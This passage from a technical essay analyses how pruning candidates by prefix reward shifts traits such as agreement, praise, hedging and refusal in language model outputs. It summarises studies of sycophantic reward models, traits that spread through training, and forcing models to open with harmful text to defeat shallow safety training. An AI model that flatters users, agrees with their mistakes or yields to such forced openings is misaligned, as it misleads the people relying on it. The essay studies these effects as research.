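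Shapira and colleagues also have a version for reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to earn higher rewards. A common form of this training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its ideal solution multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The trait's share changes by

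$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\!\big(g,\;e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}.$$

All three results divide the covariance between the trait and some weight by the average weight:

| Method | Weight on a response | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| One pruning round | 1 if it survives, 0 if not | Survival rate |
| Best-of-N | $U^{N-1}$ | $1/N$ |
| Ideal reinforcement learning | $e^{\beta r}$ | $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$ |

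Pruning can favour different traits than best-of-N and ordinary reinforcement learning do, because a response's weight in a pruning round depends on its prefix reward rather than its final reward.

### Four kinds of trait

The final reward $Y$ is the prefix reward $X$ plus whatever the score gains or loses later, $D$:

$$Y=X+D.$$

The reward tilts add up in the same way. If candidates with a trait lead by 2 points at the decision point and their lead then shrinks by 1.5 points, they finish 0.5 points ahead. A later rise in reward that all candidates share doesn't change the lead.

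A front-loaded trait is one with a negative later tilt. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't penalise the praise in the finished response, because the blunter candidates may catch up once they contain an answer to score.

A trait can raise a response's prefix reward, its final reward, both, or neither. The table shows what happens in each case when a single cut keeps the top quarter of 100 candidates, 30 of which have the trait. In this invented example, both rewards are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the trait raises any reward it affects by half a standard deviation. The correlation between prefix and final reward is 0.5 among otherwise similar responses. The percentages are approximate.

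| When the trait helps | Possible example | Prefix tilt | Later tilt | Final tilt | Share returned by best-of-100 | Share returned by pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and late | A safety warning at the start | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% | 61% |
| Early only | Praise for the question | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 30% | 35% |
| Late only | A verdict in the last line | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 55% |
| Neither | British spelling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

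A trait that helps equally at both stages doubles its share under either method. Its share is one point higher under pruning because the trait helps a response twice, at the cut and in the final choice. Pruning changes the mix substantially only where the prefix tilt and the final tilt differ. It then returns more responses whose early advantage has faded by the end, and fewer whose advantage appears late.

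Pruning can remove responses with late traits even when their openings aren't bad. A cut that doesn't depend on the closing verdict still removes many of the candidates that would end with one. Candidates that would have reached the top because of their verdict are especially at risk, since their prefix rewards don't reflect it and tend to be lower than those of rivals with the same final reward.

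These effects depend on how responses rank, so the tilts should be compared in standard deviations rather than points. If final rewards are twice as spread out as prefix rewards, a trait that adds 1 point at both stages counts half as much in the final ranking.

### Praise through two rounds

In the early-only case, 30% of the candidates open with praise, praise adds 0.5 standard deviations to the prefix reward, and the top quarter survive. The cutoff is 0.84 standard deviations above the average for candidates without praise, but only 0.34 above the average for those with it. About 37% of the candidates with praise pass, compared with 20% of the others, so candidates with praise make up 44% of the survivors.

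A second round multiplies the effect. Each round multiplies the odds of praise, meaning the ratio of candidates with it to candidates without it, by the ratio of the two survival rates:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

Suppose the second round again keeps a quarter of the responses, praise still raises the score by 0.5 standard deviations, and everything else in the score is drawn afresh. About 34% of the responses with praise now survive, compared with 18% of those without it, so the share with praise rises from 44% to about 60%. Both survival rates are lower than in the first round because more of the competing responses contain praise.

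Real prefix rewards are correlated between rounds, since each new prefix contains the old one. A candidate that scored well for its clear wording in the first round will probably do so in the second. This weakens the second round's effect on praise, because candidates without praise needed more of these other strengths to survive the first round, and they still have them in the second. If the other influences on reward have a correlation of 0.5 between rounds, about 55% of survivors contain praise, compared with 60% if the influences are independent. If those influences don't change at all, the result is the same as cutting to the top sixteenth at once, about 53%.

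Whether the other influences on reward change between rounds matters more when there are more rounds. Praise starts in 30% of candidates. If it kept its full bonus through the six halvings from 5,000 candidates to 120, its share would rise to about 83% when the other influences are new each round, and to about 60% when they stay the same. The bonus may well shrink as the rest of the response grows, which would lower both figures.

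#### What the final choice can undo

The system then chooses the survivor with the highest final reward, and in this example praise adds nothing to that reward. Survivors with praise are weaker in other respects, on average, because some of them passed the cutoff only with the bonus for praise. If those other respects also affect the final reward, the final choice favours survivors without praise, which undoes part of the bias.

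How much it undoes depends on the correlation between prefix and final reward among otherwise similar responses. For a pool of 100 with one cut to the top quarter, the approximate results are:

| Correlation | Returned response opens with praise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 31% |

Best-of-N would return praise 30% of the time in every row. At a correlation of 0.8, pruning does almost no harm here, even though praise is heavily overrepresented among the survivors. At zero, the final reward doesn't depend on the opener or anything else that raised the prefix reward, so the final choice doesn't correct the overrepresentation. After two such rounds with fresh influences, the user would get praise 60% of the time, twice the rate under best-of-N.

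A harsher cut leaves fewer alternatives for the final selection to choose from, so it corrects less of the bias toward praise. If the search kept only the top sixteenth, the returned response would open with praise about 46% of the time at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 35% for the milder cut. Pruning is therefore most worrying when the search cuts a large pool hard and early, while prefix rewards are least predictive of final rewards. A high share of praise among survivors is a warning sign, but finding out whether users get more praise requires measuring it in the returned responses.

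### When survivors become training data

A developer may skip the final choice among the survivors and train the next model on all of them. The full shift that pruning caused in the mix of responses then carries over into the training data.

If the new model reproduced the survivors' mix exactly, it would open with praise 44% of the time. Repeating the same sampling, pruning and training would raise that share to 60%, then to about 74% and about 85%. The assumption of fresh influences is more realistic here than within one search, because each new model writes new responses. If developers trained only on the returned responses, the share would rise more slowly, reaching a little over half after four generations at a correlation of 0.5. In practice, training doesn't copy a mix exactly, and developers usually add other data.

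Later reinforcement learning on the final reward wouldn't necessarily repair the damage. Shapira and colleagues show that training multiplies the odds of a trait by the ratio of the average $e^{\beta r}$ with the trait to the average without it. If the rewards in both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, this ratio is $e^{\beta\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the trait's tilt. When praise has no final tilt, the ratio is 1, so the ideal solution leaves praise at 44%.

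When praise does have a final tilt, the two effects multiply. With $\beta\tau=1$, reinforcement learning would raise the share of praise from 30% to 54% without pruning, and from 44% to 68% when starting from a model trained on the survivors. A negative tilt would lower the share, so a reward model that gives lower rewards to finished responses containing praise could correct for the praise its prefix rewards let through.

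Actual training can depart from the ideal solution. The LessWrong post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulates a task that can be completed in two ways for the same reward, and finds that training can exaggerate whichever way the model used more often at the start. A modest excess of praise in the starting model might then grow even when praise doesn't affect the reward.

#### Evidence from a training experiment

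In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) tested whether the Price equation accounts for traits that spread in this indirect way. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, not on whether it agreed with the suggestion.

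Models were trained with suggestions that were right at different rates, then tested with wrong ones. The models ended up ignoring the suggestions when these had been right at most 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing at random among four options. When the suggestions had been right more often, some models learned to follow almost every wrong one. This happened in one of three runs at 50%, and in two of three runs at each of 75% and 90%.

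Agreement spread because it was correlated with correct answers in the training data. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. At each training step, they estimated the covariance between agreement and the change in each response's probability. Averaged over the runs in each condition, the sum of these estimates over training was within 0.016 of the measured change in how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the answers.

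As the split between runs shows, the formula explains a change after the fact but doesn't predict which run will go wrong, because the covariance changes as the model learns. The experiment involved no pruning, but it shows that a selection rule can spread agreement without rewarding it. A developer therefore can't rule out a bias just by checking that the reward model doesn't directly score the trait higher. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

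The effect of a wrong reward also depends on how probable the response is at the start. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves, for a simplified model of reinforcement learning, that wrong rewards for very improbable responses have a negligible effect over a limited period of training. Responses that score below the model's initial average also generally fail to gain probability, even if their scores are wrong. An overrated opening that the model almost never writes is therefore a small risk, but repeated training on survivors could increase that risk by making the opening more common.

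### Selection for luck

A prefix reward also contains errors unrelated to any trait, perhaps because a phrase resembles text that labellers liked. Pruning favours candidates whose errors raised their reward. If quality and error contribute equally to the spread of prefix rewards, error accounts for half of the survivors' average lead in prefix reward.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, worked out how this grows with the size of the pool. They studied beam search, which repeatedly extends several partial solutions, scores them and keeps the best. In their model, one of $n$ candidates is correct, and the rest are wrong and equally good. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The correct candidate gets one draw of the error, but the best wrong candidate is the luckiest of $n-1$. Its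 expected score therefore exceeds its true quality by about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}.$$

Let $\Delta$ be the gap in true quality between the correct candidate and the others. Setting this bonus equal to the gap gives what Dalal and colleagues call the maximum useful pool:

$$\hat n=1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

| Gap divided by error, $\Delta/\sigma$ | Maximum useful pool |
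|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 2.33 | 16 |

A pool of 5,000 would need a ratio of about 4.1. The pool size a scorer can support grows exponentially with the square of this ratio, so a slightly more accurate scorer supports a much larger pool. Dalal and colleagues recommend improving the scorer before widening the search.

The formula is too strict as a limit on pruning, partly because the square root overstates the bonus for pools of ordinary size. With 15 wrong candidates it gives $2.33\sigma$, while the true average is about $1.74\sigma$. The correct candidate also doesn't need to rank first to survive a pruning round. At a ratio of 1, where the formula gives a maximum useful pool of 2.6 candidates, the correct one would survive a cut to the top half of 5,000 candidates about 84% of the time. Dalal and colleagues make the same point about beam search, which loses the correct path only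 if enough wrong paths outscore it to fill every place in the beam.

Search does not become worse than a random pick once the pool passes $\hat n$. With 16 candidates, one of them correct, and a ratio of 2.33, the correct one gets the highest score about 70% of the time, whereas a random pick would find it 6% of the time. Its chances fall as the pool grows because in this model every added candidate is wrong. When candidates come from a language model, a larger pool normally contains more correct ones, which can also score high by chance. If a quarter of all candidates are correct and the ratio is 1, best-of-100 returns a correct one about 80% of the time.

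Under the best-of-N formula, if correct candidates score higher on average and all scoring errors have the same bell-shaped distribution, correctness has a positive covariance with $U^{N-1}$ for every $N$. Random errors of this kind therefore inflate the winner's score and slow the improvement, but they can't make selection worse than ordinary sampling. When a wider search does lose accuracy, as in some of Dalal and colleagues' tests, the more likely explanations are error distributions that differ between candidates or a scorer that gives higher average scores to wrong candidates.

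Scoring errors that follow the same distribution for every response don't favour any trait. They also weaken a bias toward a trait in a single round of pruning, because a bonus of fixed size has less effect on which responses survive when scores are more spread out.

Pruning can make a trait more common even when the reward model doesn't favor it on average, if scoring errors are larger for responses with that trait. For example, a reward model might score an unusual format less reliably than a familiar one, sometimes much too high and sometimes much too low. Suppose 30% of candidates use that format. Their average prefix reward is the same as that of the rest, so comparing averages would not reveal the effect, but their standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1. Keeping the top half of all candidates leaves the format's share at 30%. Keeping the top quarter raises it to about 37%, and keeping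 the top 1% raises it to about 85%.

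## Does pruning favour agreement and praise?

No published study appears to have measured how often the responses that survive prefix pruning contain agreement or praise. The available evidence comes from complete responses. It shows how reward models score these traits and how often language models produce them, but not whether either trait is concentrated near the start of a response.

Agreement and praise also need separate treatment, because a response can flatter users while correcting them ("That's a perceptive question, but the premise is wrong") or accept a false claim in a flat tone.

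### Whether agreement pays depends on the prompt

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward tilt of agreement on factual questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds a user's mistaken belief to the question. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer and admits to being unsure. In another, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they sampled 128 responses from a language model, 64 with a hidden instruction to support the user and 64 with a hidden instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

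Agreement had a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

They next ran best-of-N with a different language model and without the hidden instructions. As N grew, the returned response endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and less often on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a system more sycophantic on one question and less so on another.

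An average over all prompts can hide increased agreement with a mistake on some of them. Suppose ordinary sampling endorses the mistake 40% of the time on every prompt. Selection raises this rate to 60% on 35 out of 100 prompts and lowers it to 25% on the other 65. The overall rate falls to about 37%, which looks like a small improvement even though responses to 35 of the prompts got much worse. A test of pruning that reported only the overall rate could therefore miss a real effect.

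The estimate of 30 to 40% has some weaknesses. The hidden instruction to agree also forbade admitting that the user might be wrong, so the agreeing responses may have sounded more assertive. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may have been scoring this style, and they did not control for length. The average reward can also be misleading about which responses rank highest. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses would each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth would win only 1% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing responses average about 0.09 points below the corrections. The test would class this prompt as tilted towards correction, yet a strict cut would keep mostly agreeing responses, because the few very bad ones don't affect the top of the ranking.

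Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why agreement can earn a higher reward. Raters may like a response that feels supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the misconception and mistake the correction for an error. The second should be more common when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings collected this way produce more sycophantic reward models, but they did not test this.

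### Newer reward models still reward agreement with mistakes

Those three reward models are fairly old. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave the right answer its highest score, which rules out cases where it couldn't identify that answer. Then they added a user's suggested answer to the prompt and checked whether the reward model's preference followed it.

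| Reward model | Favoured the user's answer when it was wrong | Favoured the user's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. AllenAI-Llama-8B shows the clearest bias towards the user's suggestion, following nearly every right suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones. DeBERTa picked the right answer to all these questions before the user suggested one, but picked a wrong answer 40% of the time after a *correct* suggestion. That looks more like errors caused by the longer prompt than a bias towards agreement.

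Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activations that corresponds to agreement and subtracting it. This technique reduced biases about length and expressed uncertainty, but it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other trade-offs. That is unsurprising, because agreeing with a correct suggestion is part of a good answer, so removing agreement from the reward altogether would discard useful information.

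The direction of the bias can differ between models even when they follow the same written principles. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three language models rank responses according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. They fitted a weighted sum of behaviour scores to each model's rankings. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

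Experiments that select among finished responses, without pruning, have also had mixed results. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), best-of-N with the reward model Starling-RM made feedback less sycophantic as N grew. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers used Skywork-Llama-8B to choose training responses and then fine-tuned models on them. Sycophancy rose by 1.5 percentage points and fell in only 2 of 20 runs.

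### How common is praise, and do reward models like it?

In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how often four recent language models praise users more than is warranted. They judged praise by the quality of the user's contribution and by what one would expect from that user, so praise for adding 5 and 5 may suit a child but not a mathematics professor. Praise was excessive in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

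The rate varied widely by subject. On moral reasoning, it was 41.9% for Claude, 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. On multiple-choice questions, Claude's rate was 1.3% in economics and 0.3% in chemistry. Qwen's rate rose from 20.4% to 37.7% when the user's message ended with "What do you think?" Most of the excess praise was for the user's answer rather than their intelligence or effort, and it often described an ordinary remark as unusually insightful.

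These differences suggest where to look for an effect of pruning. Suppose candidates with praise survive a cut 1.85 times as often as those without it, as in the earlier invented example of a cut to the top quarter. If 54% of candidates contain praise, the share among survivors is about 68%. If 0.3% contain it, the share stays below 0.6%, so a test on chemistry questions would find almost no effect, however the reward model scores praise. But the published rates combine many prompts. A rate of 54% could mean that about half of the candidates for each prompt contain praise, or that about half of the prompts always draw praise and the rest never do. In the second case, pruning a prompt's candidates could not change how often praise appears.

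Whether praise raises the reward is much less clear. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite responses to 100 questions containing opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Each pair contained a neutral version and a sycophantic one. The majority of three human raters preferred the sycophantic version about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, preferred it about 75 to 85% of the time. Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data preferred it slightly less often than people did.

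So a system that used a general-purpose language model to judge prefixes might be at greater risk from flattery than one that used these reward models. But the reward models weren't accurate. Their choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random choice. They evidently favoured sycophantic responses on different pairs than people did, and their modest overall rate of favouring such responses doesn't show this.

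The sycophantic versions also mix agreement and praise. One begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", then praises the user's question and endorses its premise. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not run an experiment that added only a compliment, which would isolate the effect of praise.

#### Reward models can learn an agreeable opener

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, came closer to isolating the effect of an opener. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of some responses in a preference dataset, varied how often it appeared on the preferred response, and trained reward models on the data. At test time, they added the same words to the response that people had rejected. A reward model that had learned to score the opener highly should then make more mistakes.

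With a standard reward model and 80% of the data contaminated, the results were:

| Chance that the opener was on the preferred response in training | Test accuracy without the opener | Test accuracy with the opener on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% |

Four words at the start of a complete response changed accuracy by seven or eight points, and the training data determined whether it rose or fell. When the opener had usually appeared in the worse response during training, the reward model learned to penalise it, which made the test easier.

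This shows that ordinary preference training can teach a reward model to score an agreeable opener independently of what follows. It doesn't show that public reward models have learned this, because real preference data rarely contain one fixed phrase in such a large share of responses. The effect was also weaker with less contamination. At 40% contamination, with the opener on the preferred response 70% of the time, accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 82.6%.

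### Do agreement and praise come in the opening words?

If the first cut comes at 2.4% of the maximum length and the maximum is 2,000 tokens, each prefix contains 48 tokens. That is enough for a compliment, a verdict and perhaps the first reason, but a trait that appears later cannot affect that cut.

The published examples of agreement put it first. In one prompt from Shapira and colleagues, the user suggests that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. The sycophantic response begins "Yes, you're basically right", and the accurate one begins "Actually, the correct answer is No". Both verdicts are clear within six words. However, the language model had hidden instructions to confirm or correct the user's answer and then justify this, which encourages it to state the verdict first. Without such instructions, a model may begin with background, or acknowledge the user's view before disagreeing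 with it.

A response to a question with a definite answer still seems likely to give its verdict early. Advice on a personal conflict is harder to classify from its opening. "It makes sense that you felt hurt" could lead to full support for the user or to a gentle explanation of why the other person was right. Both responses might look equally agreeable when pruning first happens.

There is even less evidence on where praise appears in a response. Praise for a question naturally comes before the model's answer, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models mostly praise the user's own answer, which they can do anywhere in their evaluation of it. The researchers labelled praise sentence by sentence, so someone could use the labels to measure its position, but their main results cover only how much praise a response contains.

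### Would the effect be larger on a prefix?

No study seems to have compared how strongly reward scores favour agreement or praise in prefixes and in the same responses once finished. There are reasonable arguments on both sides.

The case for a larger effect on prefixes is that an opener makes up more of a short text. In the earlier model of independent contributions, if each sentence's contribution has a standard deviation of $s$, rewards after $n$ sentences have a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{n}$. An opener that adds a one-off bonus $b$ then has a tilt, measured in standard deviations, of

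$$\frac{b}{s\sqrt{n}}.$$

The bonus stays the same size, but it affects the ranking less as other differences between candidates accumulate. It counts for about three times as much after 2 sentences as after 20. Averaging the reward over sentences gives the same result, because it divides both the bonus and the spread between candidates by the number of sentences, $n$.

However, a response that opens with a correction can also score well. If the reward model penalizes the false claim that muscle turns into fat, "Yes, you're basically right" may lower the reward at once. In that case, $b$ in the formula is negative, and pruning selects against agreement more strongly than full scoring would.

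A third possibility is that agreement sounds pleasant at first but lowers the reward later, because the response has to defend a false claim. The table compares these cases under the same model. The one-off gain or loss is $s$, and defending the false claim lowers the reward by $0.1s$ per sentence.

| Trait | Tilt after 2 sentences | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise with a one-off bonus | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
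| False agreement that costs reward immediately | −0.71 | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| False agreement that sounds pleasant, then loses reward | 0.57 | 0 | −0.22 |

The last row is the most worrying because, with 20-sentence responses, an early cut selects for false agreement while best-of-N selects against it. This case is also plausible for subjects where the reward model can't detect a false claim on its own but can detect a weak explanation. In the other two rows, pruning only strengthens a preference already present in full scoring.

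By this arithmetic, pruning would raise agreement on some prompts and lower it on others, much as best-of-N does, but the affected prompts could differ between the two methods. Real reward models don't add up independent scores for each sentence, so the numbers are only illustrative. For example, a reward model might score a compliment lower in a prefix than in a finished response because nothing useful has followed it yet.

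Existing experiments don't settle whether pruning favours agreement and praise. Li and colleagues tested their planted opener only on whole responses, so their results can't show whether it affects the reward more on fragments. The two muscle-and-fat responses are only 33 and 44 words long. If they are typical, Shapira and colleagues measured the tilts on texts hardly longer than a first prefix. In that case, their results are more relevant to an early cut than most results on full scoring, but they can't show how the tilt changes over a long answer.

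### Agreeing responses tend to be shorter

Pruning can also favour agreement through response length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, a favourable verdict was associated with a length difference of only 15 characters, which may have been zero.

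Shortness itself doesn't seem to make responses sycophantic. In a training experiment, Lamparth and colleagues penalised length until a model's average response fell from 204 tokens to 170, and found no significant difference in how often the model changed its answers under pressure from the user. A more likely explanation for any link between short responses and sycophancy is that telling people they were wrong takes more words than telling them they were right, since a critical response usually has to give reasons and soften the criticism.

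A difference of 124.5 characters is roughly 30 tokens, so responses that endorse the user will tend to finish slightly sooner. Speculative Rejection gives early finishers an advantage because it never stops them. But this matters only when a decision point falls in the short interval between the end of the agreeing response and the end of the critical one, so the effect is probably small.

The reward model's length bias may matter more. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward for a standard reward model. When such a model scores full responses, the longer, critical response gets a bonus unrelated to its honesty. At a decision point, all unfinished candidates have the same number of tokens, so the bonus disappears, and pruning may stop a critical response that best-of-N would have returned. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise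 long answers. With those models, the agreeing response would lose its advantage on a prefix.

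## Does pruning favour hedges, refusals or confident answers?

Reward models don't score all cautious openings alike. Suppose a user asks whether bleach is safe for cleaning a fish tank. One candidate begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think so", which gives an answer but expresses doubt about it. Another begins "I can't advise on hazardous chemicals", which makes an answer very unlikely. A third begins "Cleaning a tank involves several considerations", which could lead to any answer or a refusal.

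Pruning could favour one kind of cautious opening without favouring the others, because hedges, refusals and vague preambles do different things. A hedge shows the reader how far to trust an answer. A refusal withholds the answer, and whether it is right to do so depends on the request. A vague preamble only delays the answer. The grading scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) does not fully separate these categories, since it puts hedging in the same grade as a partial refusal.

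### An uncertain opening lowers the reward

Fein and colleagues also tested expressions of uncertainty. They took questions with known answers from four benchmarks and wrote a direct version of each answer, beginning "The answer is", and a hedged version, beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". An ideal reward model would rank the direct right answer first, followed by the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer.

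The first two columns of figures below are simple averages over the four benchmarks:

| Reward model | Preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer | Preferred a hedged right answer to a direct wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer had a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
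| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

Accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. With Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model at the time, a direct wrong answer scored higher than a hedged correct one more than half the time. DeBERTa lost the least, but its accuracy was close to chance even without the hedge.

The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. The four newer models preferred the direct version of the right answer at least 99% of the time even on the mathematics questions they got wrong. The one clear exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, where the wrong options are chosen to look believable.

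This is close to a test of openings, because the hedge comes first and the response is only one sentence long. The result is evidence against the idea that pruning favours hedges. The main limitation is that each sentence was a complete answer. By the first cut, a real candidate may have hedged and then started to explain, and the explanation could reduce the penalty for hedging.

If a hedge lowers the reward by a fixed number of points, it should matter most at the first cut, for the same reason that a one-off bonus for praise does. Pruning would then remove some hedged responses that best-of-N would have returned. It would also favour responses that express doubt late. A response that starts by advising the reader to check with a specialist may be cut early, while one that ends with the same advice would be scored as a confident answer at the early cuts.

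The penalty on hedging probably comes partly from the people who label the training data. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters were biased against expressions of doubt. But this bias can reverse when the labels come from another source. According to *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), labels based on ratings from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, favoured hedges such as "appears to be" and "likely", which can come anywhere in a response. A reward model trained on those labels might reward hedges.

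### Higher accuracy, but more confident errors

Removing hedged candidates can improve accuracy and still leave the user worse off. Suppose 30% of candidates hedge, and the language model hedges for good reason, so that 40% of the hedged candidates are right compared with 70% of the others. A hedge costs half a standard deviation of prefix reward, and the search keeps the top quarter. The hedged share then falls from 30% to about 18%. If the cut otherwise ignores correctness, the mix changes as follows:

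| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 61% | 65% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 18% | 11% |
| Wrong answers without a hedge | 21% | 25% |

The score on a benchmark that counts only right answers would rise, but the user would be more likely to get a wrong answer with no warning. These numbers are invented, but the pattern will appear whenever hedged answers are wrong more often than confident ones and the reward model scores them lower for hedging.

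Pruning has little effect on hedging if few candidates hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models trained with human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while their counterparts without that training used more expressions of doubt.

### Sounding certain is different from answering directly

A reward model that penalises doubt may also penalise emphatic certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with added expressions of certainty an average of 0.82. In the human preference data, such expressions were slightly more common in the rejected responses. A response that opens with "I'm absolutely certain that" may therefore score lower than one that simply gives the answer.

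Stated confidence does seem to help when the alternative is stated doubt. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of responses from RewardBench. They then compared identical responses with high confidence (7 to 10) and low confidence (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even for responses that the dataset marks as the worse of the pair. When the worse response had the high number and the better one the low number, the worse response won much more often than before.

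This shows a bias towards high confidence scores on the last line of a response, but it doesn't show one towards confident openings. Unfinished prefixes don't include that line, so the score can influence best-of-N but not an early cut. If anything, pruning weakens this bias, because it removes some candidates that would have ended with a high score.

Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They checked whether reward models preferred a higher label on the questions they could answer correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for DeBERTa, so the reward for stated confidence follows correctness only loosely.

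A training experiment suggests how pruning might increase the pressure towards confidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model to earn higher rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B. Its stated confidence stayed at the starting level until they added a length penalty. Responses then got shorter, but confidence rose and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. They attribute this to the model turning to other ways of earning reward when one is blocked. Pruning might have a similar effect if it compares unfinished candidates of the same length, since length can't separate them and confident wording might count for more. This is speculative, because making every candidate the same length is different from penalising long ones.

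### A refusal usually shows in the first few words

The opening of a response predicts the rest most clearly in refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

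They then took the versions of these models without safety training and forced each response to begin with a refusal. The models wrote the rest themselves. The table shows how often the result was harmful:

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

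Qi, Panda and colleagues found that starting a response with a few words of refusal made a model without safety training nearly as safe as a trained one. When they forced trained models to start with a few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. They call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, and the rest of the response follows from them.

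These results concern the model that writes the candidates, not the reward model that scores them. They imply that a pool of candidates splits into refusals and answers almost at once. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) relies on this to detect refusals after a few tokens. The prefix at an early cut is therefore a good indication of whether a candidate will be a refusal, as in the bank-hacking example. If the reward model scores refusals highly for a given prompt, it can do so both at the cut and at the end, and pruning should return them about as often as best-of-N does.

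Later work has tried to make safety training affect later parts of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages, and between the 20th and 100th tokens they suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models given standard training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal recognition of harm becomes clearer as a harmful response gets longer, and that inserting certain special tokens brings out that recognition.

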